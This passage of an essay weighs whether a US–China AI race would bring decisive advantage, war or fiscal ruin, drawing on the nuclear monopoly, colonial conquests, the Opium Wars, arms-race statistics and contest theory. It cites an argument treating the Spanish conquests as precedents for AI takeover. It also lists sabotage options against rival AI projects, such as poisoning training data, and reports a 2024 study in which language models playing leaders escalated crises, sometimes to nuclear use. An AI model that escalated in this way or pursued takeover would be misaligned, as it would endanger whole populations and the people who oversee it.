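| 1945 | 2 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
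| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran |
| 1947 | 13 | United States announces the Marshall Plan |
| 1948 | 50 | Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | Blockade ends; first Soviet nuclear test |
| 1950 | 299 | Korean War begins |
| 1952 | 841 | First American test of a hydrogen bomb |

Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. The assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. In 303 practice runs no crew hit its target, and half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

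The Soviet Union could not strike back at American cities, but it had about 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect, in two to six months.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. The American atomic monopoly did not deter Stalin from this, but it may have limited how far he went. Soviet forces did not jam the radars that guided the airlift, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones to manage the air routes. They also let food and coal into West Berlin from the surrounding Soviet zone. In October, American intelligence judged that this trade still met most of the city's needs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

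*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed it during the crisis. The deaths of about 27 million Soviet citizens in the last war gave them another good reason to avoid a new one. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Europe in July as a warning, but none had the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

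Holloway thinks the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin more careful about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would invite more pressure. It also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or stop the Communists from winning the Chinese civil war. This was a partial advantage, and a fairly modest one for a country whose main rival had no nuclear weapons.

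The American advantage in usable weapons was larger just after the nuclear monopoly ended than during it. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on Soviet targets, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. North Korea invaded the South that month anyway, with Stalin's support, and China later entered the war against American troops. American officials studied using the bomb in Korea and found few good targets there. Bombing China would have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed.

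### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, argued that striking first could count as defence, because a country that built forces intended for America's eventual destruction had already committed an act of war. In December 1947, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini had urged a similar change of policy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider it. The air force chief of staff removed Anderson in 1950 for publicly recommending a preventive war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable discusses, argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than scholars often suppose.

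Preventive war against the Soviet Union never became American policy, partly because it would not have worked. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. *NSC 68*, a government strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because bombing would neither make the Kremlin surrender nor stop the Red Army from taking most of Eurasia. The paper added that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans and would make it harder to build a stable peace afterwards.

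Truman wrote in his memoirs that war does not prevent anything "except peace", although Gentile warns that Truman was partly reading later ideas back into the period. A CrimeReads article suggests that Truman put off deciding when the military could use the bomb because he did not want to think about using it again.

Truman's restraint shows that a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history was not enough by itself to produce a plan that the government was willing to carry out. But nobody offered Truman a quick victory with acceptable losses, so a president with truly decisive AI might not hold back as he did.

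### How the monopoly ended

American officials overestimated how long their nuclear lead would last. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one 11 months later. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* finds that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and knew more than anyone, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy.

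Groves had good reason to be confident, because he had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium. A shortage of uranium was one of the main things that slowed the Soviet project. But countries that looked for uranium found that it was fairly common, and Stalin could order people to search Central Asia for it regardless of the harm to them. American control over advanced chips may last longer, because China cannot get chip-making machines by prospecting, as the Soviet Union did with uranium.

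Spying also shortened the American nuclear lead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) estimates that without this help the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

If the American nuclear monopoly had lasted until 1952 instead of 1949, the United States would have had 841 bombs when it ended rather than 170. Those extra years would have mattered more than the earlier ones. The same could be true of an AI lead that needed factories to turn it into weapons. Most of its military value might come near the end, so even a short delay in a rival's progress could matter a great deal.

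Later American advances brought no lasting superiority either. The Soviet Union matched the hydrogen bomb in three years and, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013), eventually matched smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy too.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Technological leads have sometimes been decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. Their opponents fought mainly with stone, wood and bronze, so the Spaniards were thousands of years ahead in metalworking.

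Disease and political divisions, as well as technology, helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs and Incas. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long fought the Aztecs. By then smallpox had reached the city and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic that may also have been smallpox had killed the emperor, and Pizarro arrived at the end of the civil war over the succession. Peoples the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), names disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons as the main causes of the Spanish victories.

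Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that these conquests are precedents for an AI takeover, because small groups with a limited advantage in technology and a larger one in strategy and experience gained control of whole empires. His reading of how these advantages worked together is fair, since steel and horses let a few hundred men survive long enough to find allies, who supplied the manpower. A country with much better AI might likewise exploit a rival's internal divisions instead of fighting the whole country at once.

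Surprise also mattered. Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants because he did not see 168 strangers as a serious threat. Chinese leaders have watched American AI for years and would not underestimate a known weapon in the same way, though they might underestimate one that nobody had imagined.

The advantage faded where the defenders had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile captured Spanish horses, learned to fight on horseback, and drove the Spaniards out of most Mapuche territory after 1598. They kept their independence until the 1880s.

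### The Opium Wars

Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War (1839–42) is a closer comparison, because China was the world's most populous state and had a working government. Its army had around 800,000 men, but they were scattered across the empire, and many carried matchlock muskets of a design about two centuries old. Britain sent a far smaller force with modern artillery and a few steamships.

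The most famous of the British steamships in the First Opium War, the *Nemesis*, had an iron hull and could float in water shallow enough to let it go up rivers and attack forts from behind. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government accepted terms the next month. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. Britain lost fewer than 100 men in battle, though many more died of disease. During a second war, British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860 and forced China to make further concessions.

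A lead of some decades in most weapons therefore let Britain impose its will on a great power. But its demands were limited. Britain wanted trade and legal privileges, and the Qing dynasty went on governing China until 1912. China might have resisted much harder if Britain had demanded that the dynasty give up power.

How long a technological lead lasted depended on how the country that was behind responded. China bought and built steamships from the 1860s but changed its government and schools slowly, and Japan defeated it in 1895. Japan's technology had been no better than China's when American steamships arrived in 1853, but it reorganised its whole state and had beaten Russia by 1905. Today's China makes more manufactured goods than any other country, and in its ability to respond it looks much more like the Japan of 1900 than the China of 1840. It can also destroy cities in a country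 that threatens it, which neither of them could do.

### Leads that spread through an economy

Britain could send steamships to China because it had industrialised first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that how much a country gains from an industrial revolution depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates a new industry and takes most of the profits. Dominating a new industry is a common explanation for why countries rise. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and leads to further inventions in each of them.

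A modest productivity gain across much of an economy can raise output more than a large gain in one small industry. If a country invents a technology that raises productivity by 50 percent in an industry that makes up 2 percent of its economy, its total output rises by 1 percent. If a rival uses a different technology to raise productivity by 10 percent across 40 percent of its economy, its output rises by 4 percent.

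Ding supports his theory with three historical cases:

- **Britain in the Industrial Revolution.** Cotton was the spectacular new industry, but Ding attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.
- **The United States before 1914.** Germany dominated the chemical industry and made more than 80 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment, helped by a broad system of engineering education.
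- **Japan in the late 20th century.** Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not. Ding's explanation is that American firms put computers to use across more of the economy and American universities trained more people in software.

The Japanese case is the most useful of the three because the older theory made a clear prediction about it that proved wrong. Ding's account suggests that having the best AI model matters less than having many engineers who can adapt good models to hospitals, factories and offices, and that AI will take decades to affect national power. China's emphasis on applications fits this account better than an American push for superintelligence does, although Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading new technologies.

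The theory's main weakness is that three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from everything else that changed. America's size is an obvious alternative explanation. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the American economy in 1913 was about 2.3 times as large as Britain's, mostly because the United States had 2.1 times as many people. Its output per person was only about 8 percent higher. Ding can reasonably reply that he is explaining productivity, and that China and Russia had large populations without becoming leading industrial powers. But military power depends on total resources and on what a government does with them. The Soviet Union became a nuclear superpower while still much less productive than the United States.

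Even the winners in Ding's cases could influence other powers but not control them. In 1860 Britain had about a fifth of the world's manufacturing and the strongest navy, but it could not dictate to France, Russia or the United States.

### Stronger countries that lost

Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that superior power is not enough to subdue a weaker country, and calls all three American interventions an "abject failure". That description is fair for Vietnam. The United States had more than 500,000 troops there at the peak, lost about 58,000 over the course of the war, and dropped more bombs on Indochina than it had in all of the Second World War, but North Vietnam still took Saigon in 1975.

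American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within about five weeks in 2001, and the invasion of Iraq reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. In both invasions, the technology worked as its advocates had promised. The failures came afterwards, when the United States tried to build governments that could survive without American support. The Taliban returned to Kabul in 2021. Saddam Hussein's regime never regained power in Iraq, but years of insurgency and civil war followed, and Iran gained much of the influence that Washington had hoped for.

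These outcomes fit a wider pattern. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) finds that the much stronger side won about 70 percent of unequal conflicts after 1800 but only around half of those after 1950. The political scientist Andrew Mack suggested in 1975 that one reason stronger sides lose is that they give up first, because only the weaker side is fighting for its survival. Outside help matters too. North Vietnam, for example, received large quantities of Soviet and Chinese weapons.

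Mateusz leaves out the cases in which the United States did impose its will. It occupied Japan and, with its allies, West Germany after 1945, and both became stable democracies. But it first had to defeat them completely in a war that killed tens of millions, and both populations then had strong reasons to accept American protection against the Soviet Union. This is much closer to what Mateusz considers morally unacceptable than to the easy dominance that race advocates hope for.

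AI might make it easier to occupy a country. Machines could patrol streets and watch a whole population, and voters at home might tolerate a war in which few of their own soldiers died. A government willing to use such tools could perhaps hold territory that the United States could not hold in 2010. A democracy that did this would find it harder to claim that it was spreading its values.

### What the cases share, and what AI might change

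A lead was decisive in these cases only when the weaker side could neither hurt the stronger one badly nor adapt before losing. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, and Qing China could not attack Britain. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, but it could have seized Western Europe. The Vietnamese could not harm American cities, but they won by outlasting American willingness to fight. What the stronger side demanded also helps explain the results. The Qing government could open its ports and survive, while the Taliban could not accept American terms and remain in power. The size of the technological gap does not explain the results well, since the United States was probably further ahead of the Taliban than Britain was of China.

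An advocate of racing can object that none of these technologies could do research. Machine tools made better machine tools and computers helped design better computers, but people still had to come up with the ideas. Nuclear weapons did not speed up the development of better ones. An AI that did research could prevent a rival from catching up and might also find a way past the obstacles that stopped earlier leaders.

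The nuclear monopoly shows how much difference faster progress might make. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Norris, 22 years after Hiroshima. If everything had moved ten times as fast, the United States would have had that arsenal, with the missiles to deliver it, before the end of 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test. The military argument against preventive war would no longer have held. But reactors, uranium mines and missile factories would have had to speed up along with the laboratories, and American planners in 1948 lacked bombs and trained crews more than they lacked ideas.

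Truman might have refused to attack even then. But his rival would have had no nuclear weapons, while an American government racing for superintelligence today would face a rival that already has hundreds.

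## Whether racing makes war more likely

A country that expects to become much weaker than its rival may decide to fight before that happens. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's rearmament would leave them outmatched by about 1917, though historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War. An AI race could create a similar fear. It could also lead each side to misjudge the other's strength or rush decisions in a crisis, and it could give the United States and China more reason to fight over Taiwan.

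### Attacking before it is too late

Suppose Chinese leaders are considering an attack on American data centres. Let *q* be the chance that the United States would otherwise gain a decisive advantage and use it to threaten China's survival. Let *s* be the chance that the attack would prevent this, *L* the loss to China if it happened, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including the danger of nuclear war. The attack is worthwhile only if

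*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

*q* combines the probabilities of three claims: that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that China might doubt each of these. The table gives each claim an invented probability and sets *C* at 30 percent of *L*.

| | Today | AI visibly improving itself | The same, with believable American restraint |
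|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The United States is about to get one | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| It would use it against China's survival | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Combined chance (*q*) | 15% | 41% | 16% |
| Chance of success needed to justify an attack | No attack is justified | 74% | No attack is justified |

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, argues that the United States should address the third doubt by committing itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. It might make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or train its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. But consequences that restrain the United States today might seem trivial if it became much more powerful, and a later president might have different intentions. Still, China would not need a permanent guarantee if it expected to catch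 up.

Washington might have to reassure China even if private companies owned the AI. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a country is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits the inequality, because a country that already has AGI may have better weapons, which raise *s* and lower *C*, and its leaders have seen what the technology can do. The United States could therefore be the attacker. At least one American analyst has already urged Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if China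 makes a surprise breakthrough.

According to a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the danger of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country's advantage will last. Advocates of racing make these same claims. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a dilemma in this, writing in his newsletter Import AI that teaching leaders to take powerful AI seriously might make them more willing to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from a RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI, in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

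The history of the nuclear age is somewhat reassuring. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking it in 1969, but neither did. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but none of these three countries had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think either country might risk one to avoid being dominated.

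### Misjudging who is stronger

Two countries can also go to war because each expects to win. Suppose they are fighting over something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the United States has a 60 percent chance of winning, the United States will accept any settlement worth more than 50, and China will accept any worth more than 30. That leaves 20 to bargain over. If China instead thinks its own chance is 65 percent, it will reject anything worth less than 55. The two countries' minimums then add up to 105, more than the 100 at stake, so no settlement can satisfy both.

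AI makes such disagreements more likely because its military value is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons or communications. The rival could not reveal the hack without losing its advantage, because the victim would repair the damage.

Nuclear weapons make this route to war less likely because they make fighting more destructive. If each side expects to lose 50 in a war instead of 10, one country will accept as little as 10 and the other as little as 15, so there are many deals that both would accept. The greatest danger is therefore a war that both governments expect to stay limited.

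### Automated decisions in a crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. The World Economic Forum (2018) retells the episode to introduce a RAND study of AI and nuclear war.

Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Even if it never misses a real attack, only about 1 percent of its alarms will be genuine. Petrov could check the alarm against knowledge the system did not have, but nobody would have the chance to do that if the system launched missiles by itself.

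Scharre fears an arms race in speed, and such a race could extend to nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that is losing ground may be the most tempted to automate nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Promises of human control, such as the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, reduce this danger but may not stop people from relying too heavily on a computer's advice. Government Executive (2018) reported on a workshop where experts considered AI advisers for commanders facing a nuclear decision. The AI's advice could lead to much better decisions, or to catastrophically worse ones if an enemy had fed it false data.

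In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment is a good reason to test newer ones before a government relies on their advice.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China and the United States might fight over Taiwan even without an AI race, and a race makes the island more valuable because of its chip factories. China could damage American AI by destroying or blockading those factories, without attacking the American mainland. If the American stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, two years without new chips would leave it at a quarter of its expected size.

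American export controls could make attacking Taiwan more attractive to China, because China would have less to lose in a war if it already could not buy Taiwan's best chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator then raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players whose governments seem to be falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader. The game shows what its designers and players find plausible, which is much weaker evidence than the behaviour of real governments.

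China could not expect to capture a working chip industry in Taiwan, because the factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Destroying the factories would not stop an American project that already had its chips. The factories therefore give China a stronger reason to attack early in a long race than in its last months. The United States can weaken that reason by making more chips elsewhere, but it would then have less reason to defend Taiwan.

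### What statistics show about arms races

The political scientist Michael Wallace published the best-known statistical study of arms races and war in 1979. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those preceded by an arms race were about 20 times as likely to become wars as the others. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker connection.

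| | Disputes | Became wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, after an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Wallace, no arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |
| Diehl, after a mutual build-up | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Diehl, no mutual build-up | 74 | 10 | 14% |

Wallace's results depended heavily on how he counted wars. Erich Weede objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate cases, one for each pair of enemies. If three countries fight three others, this method can count one war as nine. Diehl combined such cases.

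Wallace and Diehl also defined arms races differently. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending and counted a high product as a race. If both countries increased spending by 10 percent a year, the product would be 100. It would also be 100 if one increased spending by 25 percent and the other by 4 percent, which looks more like one country arming alone. Diehl required both countries to increase spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years.

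Later studies mostly supported a weaker version of Wallace's claim. In 1997 Susan Sample compared the competing measures and found that disputes during mutual build-ups were more likely to become wars. Many of the exceptions came after 1945, when nuclear weapons may have made governments more careful. Wallace had looked only at countries already in a dispute, so he could not tell whether arms races caused disputes or deterred them. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison compared rival countries in years with and without arms races, and found that both disputes and wars were more common in years with them.

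None of this proves that arms races cause war, because countries also build weapons when they already expect to fight. Suppose that, of 100 disputes, 20 are between bitter enemies and 80 are between milder rivals. Half of the bitter disputes and 5 percent of the milder ones become wars, whether or not the countries are racing. If 80 percent of the bitter disputes and 10 percent of the milder ones follow an arms race, then 35 percent of the disputes that follow a race will become wars, compared with about 7 percent of the rest. That is almost a fivefold difference, even though racing has no effect in this example.

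The studies are even less informative about AI because they measure total military spending. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, so the United States and China would not have met Diehl's test however much they spent on AI. The studies also include very few races between two nuclear powers. In the largest, the Cold War, the superpowers never fought each other directly, but they came close in 1962.

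### Threatening each other's AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of an attack could prevent a race instead of turning it into a war. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others with AI would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Rivals would fear the project whether or not the state could control its AI, since a superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger them too.

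A government could choose from several levels of sabotage:

- It could spy on the project.
- It could secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
- It could openly use cyberattacks to disable data centres or their power plants.
- It could bomb the data centres.
- It could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals already deter each other by being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, a stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the stand-off from turning into a war, they want governments to agree on what each level of sabotage means, allow inspections, build data centres far from cities,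 and leave them unfortified. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because it would slow both rivals down.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and happens mostly inside computers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that limited knowledge of a rival's progress makes MAIM much less stable than nuclear deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues, however, that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch it unprepared.

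Even with good intelligence, governments would still have to decide what limits on AI development to enforce. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that waiting until AI was automating its own research would leave too little time to act, so governments would need clearer limits that apply earlier. But earlier limits would forbid more ordinary commercial work, and a threat to go to war over them would be less believable.

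Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise broader objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. The threat of attack might even encourage racing, because a country that thought it could finish before being attacked would have a reason to hurry.

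Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that bombing is probably unnecessary, because secret sabotage could ruin a training run. Training runs often fail unpredictably, which would help to hide the sabotage. But secrecy makes sabotage a poor deterrent, since a government that blames faulty chips has no reason to change its plans. A suspicious government might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Open attacks are a clearer warning, but they are much more likely to lead to war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which showed that data centres can be military targets. But Iran was already at war, so the attacks are little evidence of whether a country would start one to stop a rival from training AI.

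*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable. Resilience lowers *s* in the inequality, making an attack less tempting because it would achieve less. It would also weaken MAIM, because a country that could protect its data centres would have less to fear if it made a bid for dominance. The choice between resilience and vulnerability depends on whether such a bid or a mistaken attack is the greater danger. Since governments would have trouble telling a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development, MAIM seems more useful as a warning about how rivals might behave than as a policy to rely on.

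### Whether faster development would be safer

Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects it to last 15 to 30 years if development continues at its current pace, and thinks a faster but more open transition would leave less time for mistakes.

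AGI might also help governments avoid war. Kreps imagines systems that forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might lead to fighting. Governments would have to agree on common ways to test their models and present the results, but they would not have to share the models. If American and Chinese systems made similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

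Her proposal works only if governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of data centres. She admits that a country could gain by hiding its work while others were open. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, adds that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. He also expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even if countries don't speed up.

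Openness could also make a preventive war more likely. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell showing that a shift in power can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. A country that knows it will soon be at a rival's mercy has more reason to attack than one that is unsure. Kreps's plan would therefore do more to prevent wars that start by mistake than wars a government chooses because it has judged the situation correctly.

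## Whether the race could bankrupt a state

An arms race costs money even if it never leads to war. A government that borrows in its own currency, as the American and Chinese governments mostly do, can always create money to pay its lenders, so it does not go bankrupt the way a company does. But it can borrow so much that it has to choose between high inflation, large tax rises and deep spending cuts.

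### How contests waste resources

Economists use the word "contest" for a competition in which every side pays, whether or not it wins. Suppose two equally strong countries compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A country that spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If *V* is 100 and each country spends 10, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A country that raises its spending to 20 improves its chance to 67 percent, which adds about 17 to its average winnings and costs 10. Its rival has the same reason to spend more. Neither gains by spending more once each spends 25, a quarter of the prize. Together they have then spent half the prize's value, and each has the same chance of winning as if both had spent 1.

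The waste is greater if the country that spends more always wins. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that no fixed amount is a good choice, because the rival could spend slightly more and take everything. Instead, each of two rivals picks its spending at random, with every amount from zero to the prize's value, *V*, equally likely. Each spends *V*/2 on average, so their combined spending averages *V*. With more contenders, each spends less on average, but the average total stays the same.

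| How the winner is decided | Rivals | Average spending by each | Total | Total if all think the prize is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds follow shares of spending | 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Odds follow shares of spending | 4 | about 19 | 75 | 150 |
| Highest spender always wins | 2 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Highest spender always wins | 4 | 25 | 100 | 200 |

If two countries think a prize worth 100 is worth 200, they together spend 100, its entire real value, even when each country's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the highest spender always wins, they together spend 200 on average.

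Belief in a decisive advantage encourages both kinds of waste, because countries that hold it think the prize is enormous and that even a small lead wins all of it. Fear of losing raises the stakes further. If winning brings 100 and losing costs 100, the difference is 200, so each country spends 50 when its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. On average, each ends up 50 worse off than if there had been no contest.

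Hillman and Samet also find that cautious contenders spend less, and that a high cost of entry reduces the waste. If competing for a prize of 100 requires spending at least 50, each of two rivals stays out half the time, and their total spending averages 75. This may apply to frontier AI, which few countries can afford to attempt. In the model, the money buys only a chance of winning, but a data centre can serve paying customers even if its owner never takes the lead in AI.

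### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain, which depended on its navy to protect its trade and empire, built more ships in response. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and steam turbines that made it faster than older battleships. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain lost much of its large lead. British naval leaders accepted this partly because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships, and because British shipyards could build faster than German ones.

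Each new ship cost more than the last, and Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal to let its new battleships through. In 1909, alarmed by reports that Germany was building faster, Britain decided to build eight of the new ships instead of four. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, needed about £16 million more for warships and old-age pensions, and proposed higher taxes on the rich. The House of Lords rejected his budget, which caused a constitutional crisis, but the budget became law the next year.

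Germany's economy was about as large as Britain's, but its central government had much more trouble raising money. The German states kept most of the income tax, so the central government relied on customs duties, taxes on consumption and loans. Its debt roughly doubled between 1900 and 1910. When parliament rejected an inheritance tax in 1909, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned. From 1912 Germany prioritized its army, and when war began in 1914, it had 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Britain's 29.

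The naval race strained Germany's finances without bankrupting it. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that Germany spent only about 4 percent of its national income on all its armed forces in 1913. Germany could have afforded more ships if its politicians had agreed on who should pay. A country's ability to raise taxes may therefore limit an arms race well before the size of its economy does.

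A new generation of AI chips reduces the value of every existing data centre, roughly as the *Dreadnought* reduced the value of older battleships, and the country that has spent the most on old chips has the most to lose. But old chips can still run useful models, while an old battleship had little chance against a new one.

### The Soviet military burden

The U.S. economy was perhaps twice as large as the Soviet Union's, so if the United States spent 6 percent of its output on its armed forces, the Soviet Union had to spend about 12 percent to match it.

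Nobody knows exactly how much the Soviet Union spent on its military. The official defence budget in the mid-1980s was about 20 billion roubles, or roughly 3 percent of output, which few foreign experts believed. The CIA's estimate was 6 to 8 percent until 1976, when the agency raised it to between 11 and 13 percent. It did so because it had learned that Soviet weapons factories were much less efficient than it had thought, not because it had discovered twice as many weapons. Its estimates for the 1980s were around 15 to 17 percent, and some other analysts and former Soviet officials gave 20 to 25 percent. The size of the economy was also uncertain. If it was a quarter smaller than estimated, military spending put at 15 percent of output was actually 20 percent.

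Such a burden must have slowed the Soviet economy. If the government had cut military spending from 15 to 5 percent of output and invested the difference at a hypothetical return of 10 percent, yearly growth would have been about one percentage point higher, a large gain for an economy growing by only about 2 percent a year. The armed forces also took many of the best engineers and machines.

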